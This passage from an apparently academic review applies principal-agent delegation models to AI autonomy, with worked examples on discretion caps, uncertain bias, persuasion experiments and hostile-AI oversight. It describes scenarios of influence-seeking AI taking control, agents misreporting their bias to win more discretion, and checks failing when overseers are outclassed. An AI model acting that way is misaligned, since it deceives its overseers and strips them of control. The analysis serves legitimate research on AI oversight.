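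Reach also changes how much harm a given bias does. Suppose that in each of three cases, Bob again gets an extra 4 whenever he opens a box. If he can open only Alice's three boxes, he opens all of them, including box 3, and she expects only 0.11. If he can also open boxes 4 and 5, she expects 1.57, so she should delegate to him despite his bias. But if his two extra boxes each have an average payoff of −3, he opens those too, and she expects to lose 1.13.

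In this last case, Alice should not delegate even to a perfectly aligned Bob. He would leave the bad boxes shut, but he would meet them so often that her expected payoff would be only 0.40. At the other extreme, Herrmann and colleagues note that delegating can make sense even when the agent tries to minimize the principal's payoff, if the agent's worst option for her is still better than her own best one.

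When the two parties face different problems, Herrmann and colleagues compare their scores rather than their payoffs. Both comparisons give the same answer in the example with five boxes, but they can conflict because a missed gain counts as a loss in the score. Suppose Alice would always get 1 by acting alone. Bob is equally likely to face a sure gain of 4, which he takes, or a sure gain of 10, which he refuses. Delegating would double Alice's expected payoff to 2, but Bob's score is 3 and hers is −1. Lower scores are better, so by this criterion she should not delegate. A principal who cares only about results should compare expected payoffs.

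To use either measure, she needs to know which problems the agent will face and what they are worth to her. This may be as hard to find out as the agent's bias. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn by trial and error, sometimes delegating, sometimes deciding herself, and comparing the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice as long as payoffs did not vary much. They add that this approach becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

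### When a closer agent is not the better choice

Research on delegation between humans also describes cases where alignment is a poor guide. In *Delegating to Enemies*, Gersen and Vermeule (2012) qualify the ally principle with "all else equal" and report that it fails in many cases from history and institutional practice.

The simplest reason to decide task by task is that agents differ in competence. According to *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010), the principal in the standard models prefers the agent whose aims are closest to hers if all the candidates are fully informed and differ only in their aims. In the running example, suppose one agent has b = 0.1 but knows only whether θ is above or below one half, while another has b = 0.15 and sees θ exactly. Under full discretion, the principal's loss is 0.031 with the better aligned agent and 0.023 with the better informed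 one. The best cap reduces her loss with the better informed agent to 0.018, but no restriction can bring her loss with the better aligned agent below 0.021, because that agent knows too little about θ.

Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, find that many results in this literature also depend on the assumption that outcomes are equally uncertain whichever policy the agent chooses. A coding agent that can either patch one line or rewrite a whole module does not fit this assumption, since the effects of the rewrite are much harder to predict. The principal therefore has to consider how risky the agent's options are as well as what the agent is aiming for.

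Low competence can even reverse the usual relationship between alignment and discretion. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform*, find that officials with little capacity have weaker incentives to comply with legislation. Wikisum, an archive of anonymous graduate students' notes, offers a plausible explanation. To reduce the risk of breaking the law, an official who carries out policy unreliably has to move much further from the policy he prefers, and at some point this is no longer worth the trouble.

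Jo reports that in this model, the best amount of discretion rises with the distance between the official's aims and the legislature's, presumably because an official with distant aims will try to obey a law only if it is loose. The legislature still does better with an official whose aims are close to its own, if it can choose one. Choosing an agent and deciding how much discretion to give it are therefore separate problems, and a principal who chooses an agent for its alignment may go wrong if she assumes that a more aligned agent should also get more discretion.

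Jo's own model drops the assumption that the agent is a single actor. Suppose a legislature wants a policy of 0, an agency's staff want 1, and the head of the agency thinks overruling them is worth the effort only if their policy is more than 0.3 from his own ideal. If he shares the legislature's ideal, the staff can set the policy at 0.3 without being overruled. If his ideal is −0.3, the highest they can set it is 0, which is what the legislature wants. The same would apply to a company that uses one AI system to review another's work, if each correction takes significant effort. The best reviewer might be biased in the opposite direction from the system it reviews.

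A principal who cannot commit herself to a plan can also gain from an agent with different aims. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) shows this for central banks. A government wants low inflation, but once people have signed contracts based on the inflation they expect, it is tempted to create a little more to raise employment. People foresee this and expect higher inflation from the start, so inflation rises without raising employment.

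In a simplified version of the problem, employment rises by the amount that inflation π exceeds expected inflation e, and the policymaker wants a rise of k. It minimizes π² + w(π − e − k)², where w is the weight it puts on employment, so it chooses π = w(k + e − π). People anticipate inflation correctly, so e equals π and inflation is wk. If k is 2 points, a government with a weight of 1 gets 2% inflation and no extra employment. Appointing a central banker with a weight of one half lowers inflation to 1% without reducing employment.

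Society therefore does better, up to a point, with a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. But such a banker responds too little to economic shocks, which makes employment less stable, so Rogoff finds that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

The benefit depends on the government being unable to take the decision back immediately. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff takes seriously the objection that a government would overrule a central bank that acted against its interests, but thinks legislatures are usually slow enough to give the bank some independence. Central banking is therefore an awkward precedent for AI autonomy, because a principal who is unsure about an AI system's aims has good reason to keep the power to overrule it. The precedent may still apply on a small scale, for example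 when someone asks an AI assistant to hold her to a savings plan she knows she will be tempted to break.

The last exception arises when an adviser has to work for information, which the agent in the running example gets for free. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but disagrees about what the facts are likely to be. He chooses how hard to look for evidence, and he can hide what he finds but can't falsify it.

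Disagreement makes this adviser work harder for two reasons. First, he expects the evidence to move the decision-maker toward his view. If their opinions differ by 1 and good evidence would close 80% of the gap, he expects it to reduce the squared error from disagreement from 1 to 0.04. Second, he knows that if he reports nothing, she will suspect him of hiding evidence against his opinion and move further away from it. Sometimes he will in fact be hiding such evidence, which hurts her decision. But if the difference of opinion is small enough, his extra effort outweighs this loss, so she does better with a slightly dissenting adviser than with a like-minded one.

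A small difference in preferences may not help in the same way, because an adviser who differs only in preferences has no reason to expect the evidence to bring the decision closer to what he wants. More importantly, the gain from disagreement depends on the decision-maker keeping her authority, because an adviser who can decide for himself no longer has to persuade anybody. Che and Kartik show that if she delegates, she should choose a like-minded agent, but that she does better by keeping the decision and consulting someone who disagrees with her slightly.

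This qualifies the earlier result that deciding beats advising, which assumed the agent was already informed. But it does not support giving a less aligned agent more discretion. It also depends on the adviser bearing the burden of a search that nobody can check. If the operator of an AI system can set how long it searches, there is much less reason to choose a system that disagrees.

Evidence from real legislatures is mixed too. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less under divided government, but Volden's 2002 study of state welfare programs from 1935 to 1996, cited by Jo, found no such relationship.

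### Holding the other factors fixed

Defenders of the proportionality claim can reply that its weak version only compares agents alike in everything except alignment. The box example partly supports them, since moving Bob's bias towards zero from either side never makes Alice worse off if his information stays the same. However, size alone is not enough to compare biases in opposite directions. Bob would earn her 2.00 with a bias of +4 but only 1.83 with a bias of −2. Xu's definition of misalignment avoids this problem because it ranks one agent as more misaligned than another only if the first agent's disagreement interval contains the second's.

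The defenders' reply also covers differences in competence, and it is compatible with Che and Kartik's result, since a like-minded agent is best once the principal delegates. It doesn't cover the other exceptions. Rogoff's banker and Jo's agency head can become worse choices when only their aims move closer to the principal's. In Huber and McCarty's model, an official with closer aims should get less discretion than an equally incompetent one with more distant aims. The weak version therefore also requires that the principal can stick to her own plans and that the agent is a single actor that can reliably stay within its limits. The running example meets all these conditions, and so might a single AI system doing a routine task it is good at.

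A developer can hold the other factors nearly fixed by training two versions of the same AI model and giving them the same tools for the same job. If the versions are equally accurate, she has good reason to give the better aligned one at least as much discretion. But a new generation of models usually differs from the previous one in accuracy and reach as well as alignment.

Even for a single model, it is hard to measure alignment and accuracy separately. Suppose Alice later finds a 3 in a box that Bob left shut. He may have been biased against opening boxes, or he may have been perfectly aligned and ruled out the 8. A record of good and bad outcomes doesn't separate these explanations. The record may still be enough for Alice to decide whether to give him more boxes of the same kind. But before giving him a different job, she needs to know which explanation is right, because his bias may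 carry over to the new job while his bad luck would not.

Reach is the hardest factor to hold fixed, because extending a system's autonomy usually extends its reach. An assistant allowed to send email, rather than only draft it, can make promises, receive replies and deal with strangers who want something from it. A system kept as an adviser still has some reach because, as Park notes, framing and default settings can steer a decision independently of its substance.

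Deciding task by task therefore works best for a narrow, repeated job with fixed permissions, where the principal can observe what kinds of problems come up. As she widens the range of tasks, the agent's choices must serve her in more situations, which brings her closer to the demanding standard for universal delegation. Competence can justify giving a considerably misaligned agent many separate jobs, but it is a much weaker argument for letting the agent decide for itself which jobs to take on.

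## The case that the models fail when the agent far outclasses its principal

A principal who delegates task by task still has to judge results, anticipate the problems the agent will meet, and take back jobs that go badly. Some writers on AI risk expect her to lose these abilities once the agent is far more capable than her. Delegation models would then be of little use in deciding how much authority to give it. Yet in the running example, a principal who knows less has more reason to delegate.

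### What a wider information gap does in the running example

Suppose θ can lie anywhere in a range of width W, instead of between 0 and 1. A principal who ignores the agent chooses the middle of the range and loses W²/12 on average. She still loses b² if she delegates fully, so full delegation beats acting alone whenever b is below W/√12. The threshold is 0.29 when W is 1 and 2.9 when W is 10.

When b is 0.3 and W is 1, the principal does slightly better by acting alone than by delegating fully. When W is 10, she loses 8.33 by acting alone and only 0.090 by delegating fully. Advice also becomes more useful, because the agent can now distinguish four intervals, but relying on it still gives her a loss of 0.97. The best cap is W − b, and the actions the agent uses under that cap cover 94% of the range when W is 10, compared with 40% when W is 1.

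For a given bias, then, a principal should give an agent more discretion as the agent's knowledge advantage grows. On this reasoning, people should give AI systems more autonomy as the systems surpass them, even if alignment doesn't improve.

But the calculation holds the bias fixed while the gap widens. If b grows in proportion to W, full delegation removes the same share of the loss from acting alone at every width (88% when b = 0.1W). If b grows faster than W, full delegation eventually becomes a mistake. With b = 0.1W², it is worthwhile only up to a width of about 2.9. At W = 10, the bias is 10 and the loss from full delegation is 100. A cap could prevent that loss, but it would make the agent useless.

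The calculation also keeps the harm from each decision small, because it assumes the agent always misses the principal's ideal by exactly b. With W = 10 and b = 0.3, full delegation reduces the principal's expected loss by 8.24 per decision. A one in 120,000 chance per decision that the agent causes a loss of a million would cancel that whole benefit.

Finally, in these models the principal can list the actions she permits, and the agent cannot change her beliefs or the limits she sets. Much of the disagreement about whether agency theory applies to advanced AI is over these assumptions.

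### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

*What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes two ways people could gradually lose control to AI systems. In the first, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that people can easily measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps much less in finding out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, a police force could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints instead of preventing crime.

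For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually the repairs would become too complicated for people to work out, and they would need AI systems to make them, but those systems would also be pursuing something measurable. Christiano expects people to get richer during part of this process, and thinks there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

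The second scenario involves systems that seek influence, which would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default. One reason for hope is that developers modify successful systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its performance.

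At first, influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful and look harmless. Their incentives would change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, since they could then gain more by taking control than by cooperating. A war or a serious cyberattack might give them the opportunity. The running example doesn't include this loss of control, because the principal faces one decision and the agent gains nothing it can use later.

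The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this fear does not fit what economists know about agents. Agents can earn *agency rents*, extra earnings they get because nobody else can see everything they know and do. The principal may also suffer *agency failure*, getting less of what she wants. Hanson thinks both usually grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so if people get twice as much value from their agents, they also lose about twice as much to agency problems. In the running example, this corresponds to a bias that grows in proportion to W, and such a bias never reverses the case for delegating.

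As Hanson understands it, Christiano's scenario requires agency losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that people end up worse off than before. He knows of no support for this in the academic literature. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, when outcomes are noisier, when agents are harder to replace, and when agents can coordinate more easily, but not that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Their models typically assume agents who reason perfectly, and still predict only modest losses.

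Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. He doubts that the child would do worse by choosing more capable agents, and puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is different.

The weak point in this reply is the assumption "all else equal". A more capable AI system might hide more and coordinate better with other systems, and both are on Hanson's own list. But developers can also copy software cheaply, which makes each agent easier to replace and should reduce its rents. So the list alone doesn't settle whether greater capability would make agency problems worse.

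Models with perfectly rational agents don't show what happens as agents get smarter, because the agents' intelligence never varies. An agent that reasons perfectly about a short list of actions may also be much less dangerous than one that can discover new actions.

### What agency theory leaves out

Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) answers Hanson with historical examples of child monarchs. Richard III was the official protector of the young Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. In the kingdom of Ayutthaya, the ten-year-old Athitayawong reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator overthrew him. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents whom strong institutions would punish for such betrayals. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain powerful AI systems.

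A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a list of deposed children proves little. We would also need to know whether child monarchs lose their thrones more often than adult ones. If they don't, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser may not matter much. Armstrong's examples show that a principal can lose everything to an agent, but not that this is more likely when the agent is more capable.

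For their longer review, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents. He said it did not. In his view, AI systems could earn ordinary rents and still make the people who used them richer in absolute terms. But the systems would collectively become more influential, and people would lose out if they cared about their share of influence over the future or if a conflict broke out.

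Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer. The employer's loss isn't an agency rent. Economists could therefore be right about the rents from every job without addressing Christiano's main worry. Agency theory could still help estimate how rich AI systems might become. Complex tasks that are hard to monitor tend to produce higher rents, while competition between AI systems would reduce them.

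Carlier and Davidson also consider an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than any human and pursues a badly specified goal in a way its designers never foresaw. The disaster happens while the agent does its assigned task, so it does count as an agency failure. But most agency models rule it out by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take.

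The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson the example of a principal who rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and can think of only one way to do it, carbon sequestration. If the agent knows a chemical reaction that also reduces carbon dioxide but would indirectly kill everyone, the reward gives it a reason to use that reaction. Garrett suggests that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions.

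Human employers also overlook things their employees could do, usually without disaster. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why its principals would overlook more actions, or more harmful ones. A large and sudden gap in ability would be one explanation. But agency models can't be used to determine whether such a gap will arise, or whether a particular principal has overlooked something, because the modeler has to assume the answer.

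Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also doubt that the theory behind the cap will help, because it assumes that people can "box" an AI system (confine it to its permitted actions).

Carlier and Davidson are less worried about the assumption that principals can enforce contracts, because people would stop using AI systems that they could not hold to an agreement. This is reasonable as long as people discover the problem while they can still stop. They conclude that existing agency models provide little evidence for or against these scenarios.

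In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, and that the loss would be close to total if alignment failed as badly as possible. If he is even roughly right about the worst case, a rule for granting discretion that considers only small, bounded losses leaves out most of the danger.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents don't need a different theory, because agency theory is meant to deal with hidden information and misaligned goals, even when an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. Economists already have definitions for some of the behavior that AI researchers have recently named, such as "covert subversion". This is a good reason to use agency theory to describe the problem, but it doesn't show that a particular result, such as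 a cap of W − b, still holds when the principal has much less knowledge or control than the result assumes.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) comes closest to a formal answer to Garrett's example. In its model, the principal pays an agent according to his output. She knows some of the actions he could take, but he may have others she has never considered. She therefore judges each contract by the worst result any unknown action could produce. Carroll finds that the best contract under this standard is linear, meaning it pays the agent a fixed share of output.

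*Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (2023) explains why with an example in which the agent keeps a quarter of output and the principal keeps the rest. If he can secure 1,000 for himself, she must get at least 3,000, however he earns it.

Suppose, for example, that the 1,000 comes from an action she knows about, which produces 4,800 and costs the agent 200 in effort. His share is 1,200, which leaves him 1,000 after the cost. He will switch to an unknown action only if it leaves him at least as well off, so it must produce at least 4,000 even if it takes no effort. The principal would get 3,600 from the known action and at least 3,000 from any other he would choose.

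More generally, if the known action produces y at a cost of c and the agent's share is α, she is sure of at least

(1 − α)(y − c/α).

This guarantee is largest when α = √(c/y). In the example, the best share is about 20%, which guarantees her about 3,040. A fixed bonus can offer much less protection. If she paid the agent 1,200 for any output of 1,200 or more, and the agent could produce exactly 1,200 without effort, she would be left with nothing.

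This result partly supports the idea that alignment protects a principal from surprises. An agent with a stake in what she wants can do things she never imagined without ruining her. But her protection comes from sharing the outcome with the agent, and Carroll does not show how much freedom to give an agent she cannot pay.

The guarantee also requires output to include everything the principal cares about. In Garrett's example, the principal measures carbon dioxide but not whether people survive, so a share of the measured benefit would give the agent no reason to avoid killing them. Christiano's first scenario involves the same problem on a larger scale.

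Large losses are a further problem because Carroll's guarantee holds only if output cannot be negative. His model assumes limited liability, so the agent never has to pay the principal and shares in her gains but not her losses. Suppose an unknown action is equally likely to produce 10,000 or lose 1,000,000. With a quarter share of the gains, the agent expects 1,250 from it and would prefer it to the known action, although it would be disastrous for the principal.

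*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) points out that no guarantee is possible if the principal knows none of the agent's actions. Choosing a linear contract out of caution can also leave her with much less than the best possible contract would. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports a related result, in which the gap between the two can grow in proportion to the number of actions, and a highly capable agent may have a great many.

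A principal who deals with agents repeatedly could reduce her ignorance by watching what they do. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) raises the suspicion that Carroll's result depends on her being unable to learn this way. Observation would help her with actions she can recognize and recover from, but much less with an action that does irreversible damage the first time an agent takes it.

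### Agents that can change the principal's mind

In the running example, the principal knows the agent's bias and gives its messages as much weight as they deserve. Real people may be easier to influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

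In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders were recent models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade people by providing information.

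The human experts had strong incentives and time to prepare. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI systems, 43 of them returned and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

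| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment. The same method gives a lead of 6.0 points before coaching. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

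The fourth experiment measured behavior. After each conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to have had an advantage because they could provide more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

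The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with their sense that their partner had made things up. A principal in a cheap talk equilibrium would have little reason to find 37 claims more convincing than 12 if she knew her adviser could produce as many as it liked for either side.

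A principal who misjudges the agent's bias can do worse by delegating than by acting alone. Suppose an agent with bias b = 0.5 convinces the principal that its bias is only 0.1. She sets the cap at 0.9 and loses 0.142 on average, compared with 0.083 if she had ignored the agent.

The experiments do not show that AI systems could do this to a careful supervisor. The participants were survey volunteers with little at stake, and nobody had warned them about their partner's aims. The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision about 4.5 months after the fourth experiment.

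A principal could also limit the length and speed of an agent's messages even if it couldn't judge their content. The study is therefore strong evidence that an AI system can change people's beliefs in ways the running example leaves out, but much weaker evidence that its principal would be helpless.

### Checks that rest on the same ability

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a large enough gap in ability would simultaneously weaken several of the checks a principal might use when she cannot rely on her own judgment.

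Rost's main comparison is with central banks. If a bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its officials and eventually replace its leaders, so a weakness in one check doesn't necessarily weaken the others. But all these checks work because legislators, with help from staff economists, can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to follow its reasoning, evaluate its answers or make their sanctions effective.

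Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checks misses a serious fault 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only once in a thousand cases. But if they all miss it in the same cases, because the overseers don't understand what the system is doing, it gets through once in ten. A fourth check that relied on the same understanding would not help.

Only three of the six conditions in Rost's analysis share this dependence: legitimacy, accountability, and people's ability to contest the power that others have over them. The ability to correct or shut down the system, limits on its role, and resilience when it breaks down face separate problems. Limits on its role, for instance, could erode because legislatures see the system performing well and keep giving it more work. Expanding the system's role in this way is also optimal in the running example, where the best cap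 rises with W.

The analysis assumes that the AI system at least tries to carry out its mandate, so these problems can arise even when its bias is small. This also poses a problem for the strong version of the proportionality claim, since people might be able to evaluate one of two equally aligned systems but not the other.

A defender might reply that checks are unnecessary if the system is aligned, since an agent with b = 0 does no harm in the running example. Rost would answer that people are not free if a ruler can interfere in their lives without effective control, even if the ruler is kind. A principal who cares only about outcomes still needs to find out whether b is close to zero, and the checks she would use may be the ones that have failed.

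The argument is partly true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the checks, so checks that depend on their evaluation must fail beyond that point. The definition does not establish whether AI systems will reach it. Rost responds to the related objection that standards from democratic theory are bound to condemn a superhuman authority, noting that these standards produce mixed results when applied to existing institutions. The analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often real checks fail together.

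Rost thinks it might help to have several AI systems with different objectives check each other. Christiano is more doubtful, because suppressing influence-seeking systems works only if the suppressor understands something that those systems don't. If humans can't keep up, the suppressor has to be automated as well, and it could then start seeking influence too. Several AI systems would help most if they had different weaknesses, which copies of a single model probably would not.

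## When the agent's bias is not a known number

Even a principal who can enforce any cap can't set it at 1 − b without knowing b, and with AI systems she will rarely know it. Evaluators might tell her that a system's aims are probably close to hers, or that it is harmless unless its training went badly wrong. The models can handle uncertainty about the size of a bias with fairly small changes. A bias that varies from task to task is harder to handle, because it may then be unclear what "better aligned" means.

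### A cap for an uncertain bias

Bergemann and colleagues suppose that the principal believes the agent's bias has mean m and variance s², and that it is never negative. If she sets a cap of c, an agent with bias b costs her, on average,

cb² − (2/3)b³ + (1 − c)³/3.

Raising c slightly changes this loss at a rate of b² − (1 − c)². The first term is the harm in cases where the cap binds but already exceeds what the repair needs. The second is the benefit in cases where the repair needs more than the cap allows. The average of b² is m² + s², so harm and benefit balance when

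c = 1 − √(m² + s²).

When s = 0, the formula gives the earlier cap of 1 − b. The formula holds as long as the resulting cap is at least as high as every bias the agent might have.

| Agent's bias | Average bias | Best cap | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.850 | 0.0180 |
| 0 or 0.3, equally likely | 0.15 | 0.788 | 0.0296 |
| Known to be 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.0293 |

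The second agent is better aligned on average than the third, but it gets less discretion and the principal still does slightly worse with it. This is because the harm from a bias grows with its square, so a bias of 0.3 half the time does more harm than a constant bias of 0.2.

The gap can be much wider when severe misalignment is unlikely but possible, which is how many people think about AI risk. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of no bias and a 5% chance of a bias of 0.6. Its average bias is only 0.03, but its best cap is 0.866, lower than the 0.9 cap for an agent with a known bias of 0.1. The principal's loss is also slightly higher than with that agent.

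A principal who considers only the agent's average bias adds little to her loss by choosing the wrong cap, but she underestimates the loss itself by much more. For the agent with a bias of 0 or 0.3, she would set the cap at 0.85 and expect to lose 0.018. She would actually lose 0.0304, compared with 0.0296 under the best cap. The average is therefore most misleading when she is deciding which system to use, or whether to use one at all.

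She could ask the agent about its bias and set the cap accordingly, but the agent with a bias of 0.3 would claim to have none, because that would earn it a higher cap. She could instead let the agent choose from a menu of permitted sets, but a more biased agent will never choose a tighter cap than a less biased one, and she wants the more biased agent to have the tighter cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu does better than a single cap. Their proof assumes that each type of agent can pretend to be any other.

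If the principal could learn the agent's bias before setting the cap, she would lose nothing half the time and 0.054 the other half, an average of 0.027. That is only about 9% better than the single cap.

The direction of the bias may also be uncertain. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2, so the agent wants to spend either too much or too little. Full discretion would give the principal a loss of 0.04, even though the average bias is zero, as it would be for a perfectly aligned agent. She does better to require spending between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that overspends never wants to go below 0.2, and one that underspends never wants to go above 0.8, so the lower limit affects only the underspender and the upper limit only the overspender. Her loss is therefore 0.0293, the same as if she had known the direction.

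### When it pays to reduce the uncertainty

Bergemann and colleagues call low variance in the agent's bias *interpretability*, since studying a model's behavior and internals can narrow the range of biases it might have. The word usually refers only to understanding how a model works inside.

Alignment and interpretability are perfect substitutes in setting the cap, because the cap depends only on m² + s², where m is the mean of the agent's bias and s is its standard deviation. An agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.28 has a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so it gets a cap of 0.8, the same as an agent with a known bias of 0.2. But the principal's loss is 0.027 with the first agent and 0.029 with the second, so the best amount of discretion is not a reliable measure of how useful an agent is.

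Alignment and interpretability are complements in reducing the principal's loss, so improving one makes improving the other more valuable. Suppose s is 0.1 and the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below its mean. Removing this uncertainty reduces her loss by 0.0068 when the mean bias is 0.1, but by only 0.0009 when it is 0.3. The principal gives a better aligned agent more discretion, so she gains more from making sure the agent will use it well.

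When the agent is badly aligned, less uncertainty about its bias can leave the principal worse off. She loses 0.0747 if she knows the bias is 0.4, but only 0.0726 if it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. The cap limits the extra damage if the bias is 0.5, while she gets the full benefit of a better agent if it is 0.3. This kind of symmetric uncertainty helps her whenever the best cap is less than twice the mean bias.

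This affects which training methods a developer should prefer. In one numerical example, Bergemann and colleagues consider methods that reduce average bias but make the remaining bias harder to predict. If the developer plans to give the system full discretion, the best method leaves a mean bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. If she plans to use the best cap, she should accept a standard deviation of about 0.20 to lower the mean to 0.28. The cap makes the extra unpredictability tolerable, so this advice depends on how well the cap works. Following it would be dangerous if the system could evade the cap or cause unbounded harm within it.

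### An AI that may be hostile

All the agents so far want roughly what the principal wants. In *Friend or Foe*, an unaligned AI tries to minimize the principal's payoff. She decides which patients receive a treatment. She gains 1 for each patient the treatment helps, loses 1 for each treated patient it doesn't help, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. She knows how often the treatment works in each age group, but only the AI can tell which patients within a group would benefit.

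She can restrict the AI by fixing the fraction of each group that it treats, or by limiting the information it sees so that it can't distinguish too sharply between patients. She judges each arrangement by its payoffs in the best and worst cases, weighted according to her preferences. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its information is as useful as she thinks possible. In the worst case, the AI is hostile and its information is as useful for its own purposes as she thinks possible.

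Suppose the treatment works for 4/9 of a group, and she puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the AI sees everything and treats 4/9 of the group, it could treat exactly the right patients, for a payoff of 4/9, or only wrong ones, for −4/9. The weighted average is −1/9, so she would do better to treat nobody and get 0.

Limiting the AI's information changes this. Suppose she ensures that the treatment works for at least a third of any patients the AI can single out, and lets it treat 1/6 of the group. In the best case, all of these patients benefit and her payoff is 1/6. In the worst case, a third of them benefit and she loses 1/18. The weighted average is now 1/36, so she should use the AI.

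Limits on the treatment rate can't achieve this by themselves. The rates she chooses determine how much she can gain or lose by relying on the AI, but when the AI's information is unrestricted, each unit she adds to the best-case payoff still lowers the worst-case payoff by one unit. A cap works better in the running example because she knows the agent overspends and can restrict the actions where overspending does the most harm. A hostile AI could do harm with any action, so she has no comparable set of actions to restrict.

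The best restrictions on information limit one kind of evidence and not the other. In a group where most patients would not benefit, she should let the AI see evidence that identifies patients the treatment would help, but restrict evidence that identifies those it would not help, because a hostile AI needs that evidence to choose the worst patients to treat. In a group where most patients would benefit, the default is to treat everyone and the AI's task is to pick out exceptions, so she should do the reverse.

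As the principal becomes less cautious, she first relies on the AI in groups where the treatment works about half the time. *Friend or Foe* gives an example with three age groups. The last column, derived from the model, gives the largest weight she can put on the worst case and still find the AI worth using.

| Age group | Treatment works for | Largest weight on the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
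| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

She can protect herself better from a hostile AI when the treatment works for more of the group. If it works for 10% of a group, no restriction on information can guarantee that it works for more than 10% of the patients the AI selects. She can therefore lose at least 0.8 for each patient a hostile AI treats. If the treatment works for 4/9 of the group, she can reduce that loss to almost 1/9. With an aligned AI, she gains up to 1 per patient in both groups.

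She gives up least by letting the AI choose when she is least sure what to do, which goes against the natural idea of starting an AI system on the clearest cases. However, the result mainly concerns uncertainty about the right action, not stakes. If a failed treatment did more harm than a successful one did good, the dividing line would move above one half.

*Friend or Foe* supports a form of the ally principle. As the principal gives less weight to the worst case, she relies on the AI in more groups and lets it see more. But the AI gains discretion because she is more optimistic about its aims, and the model does not include the distance between its aims and hers. The model also assumes that nature sides with a hostile AI, and it leaves partly aligned systems to future work. For a system that merely overspends by 0.1, preparing for the worst case would waste most of the system's value.

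### Advice from an AI that may be hostile

A principal who keeps the decision herself has a similar problem when she asks such a system for advice. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies an adviser that reports its beliefs honestly with a known probability, and otherwise might say anything. The principal wants the best guarantee she can get against whatever it might say.

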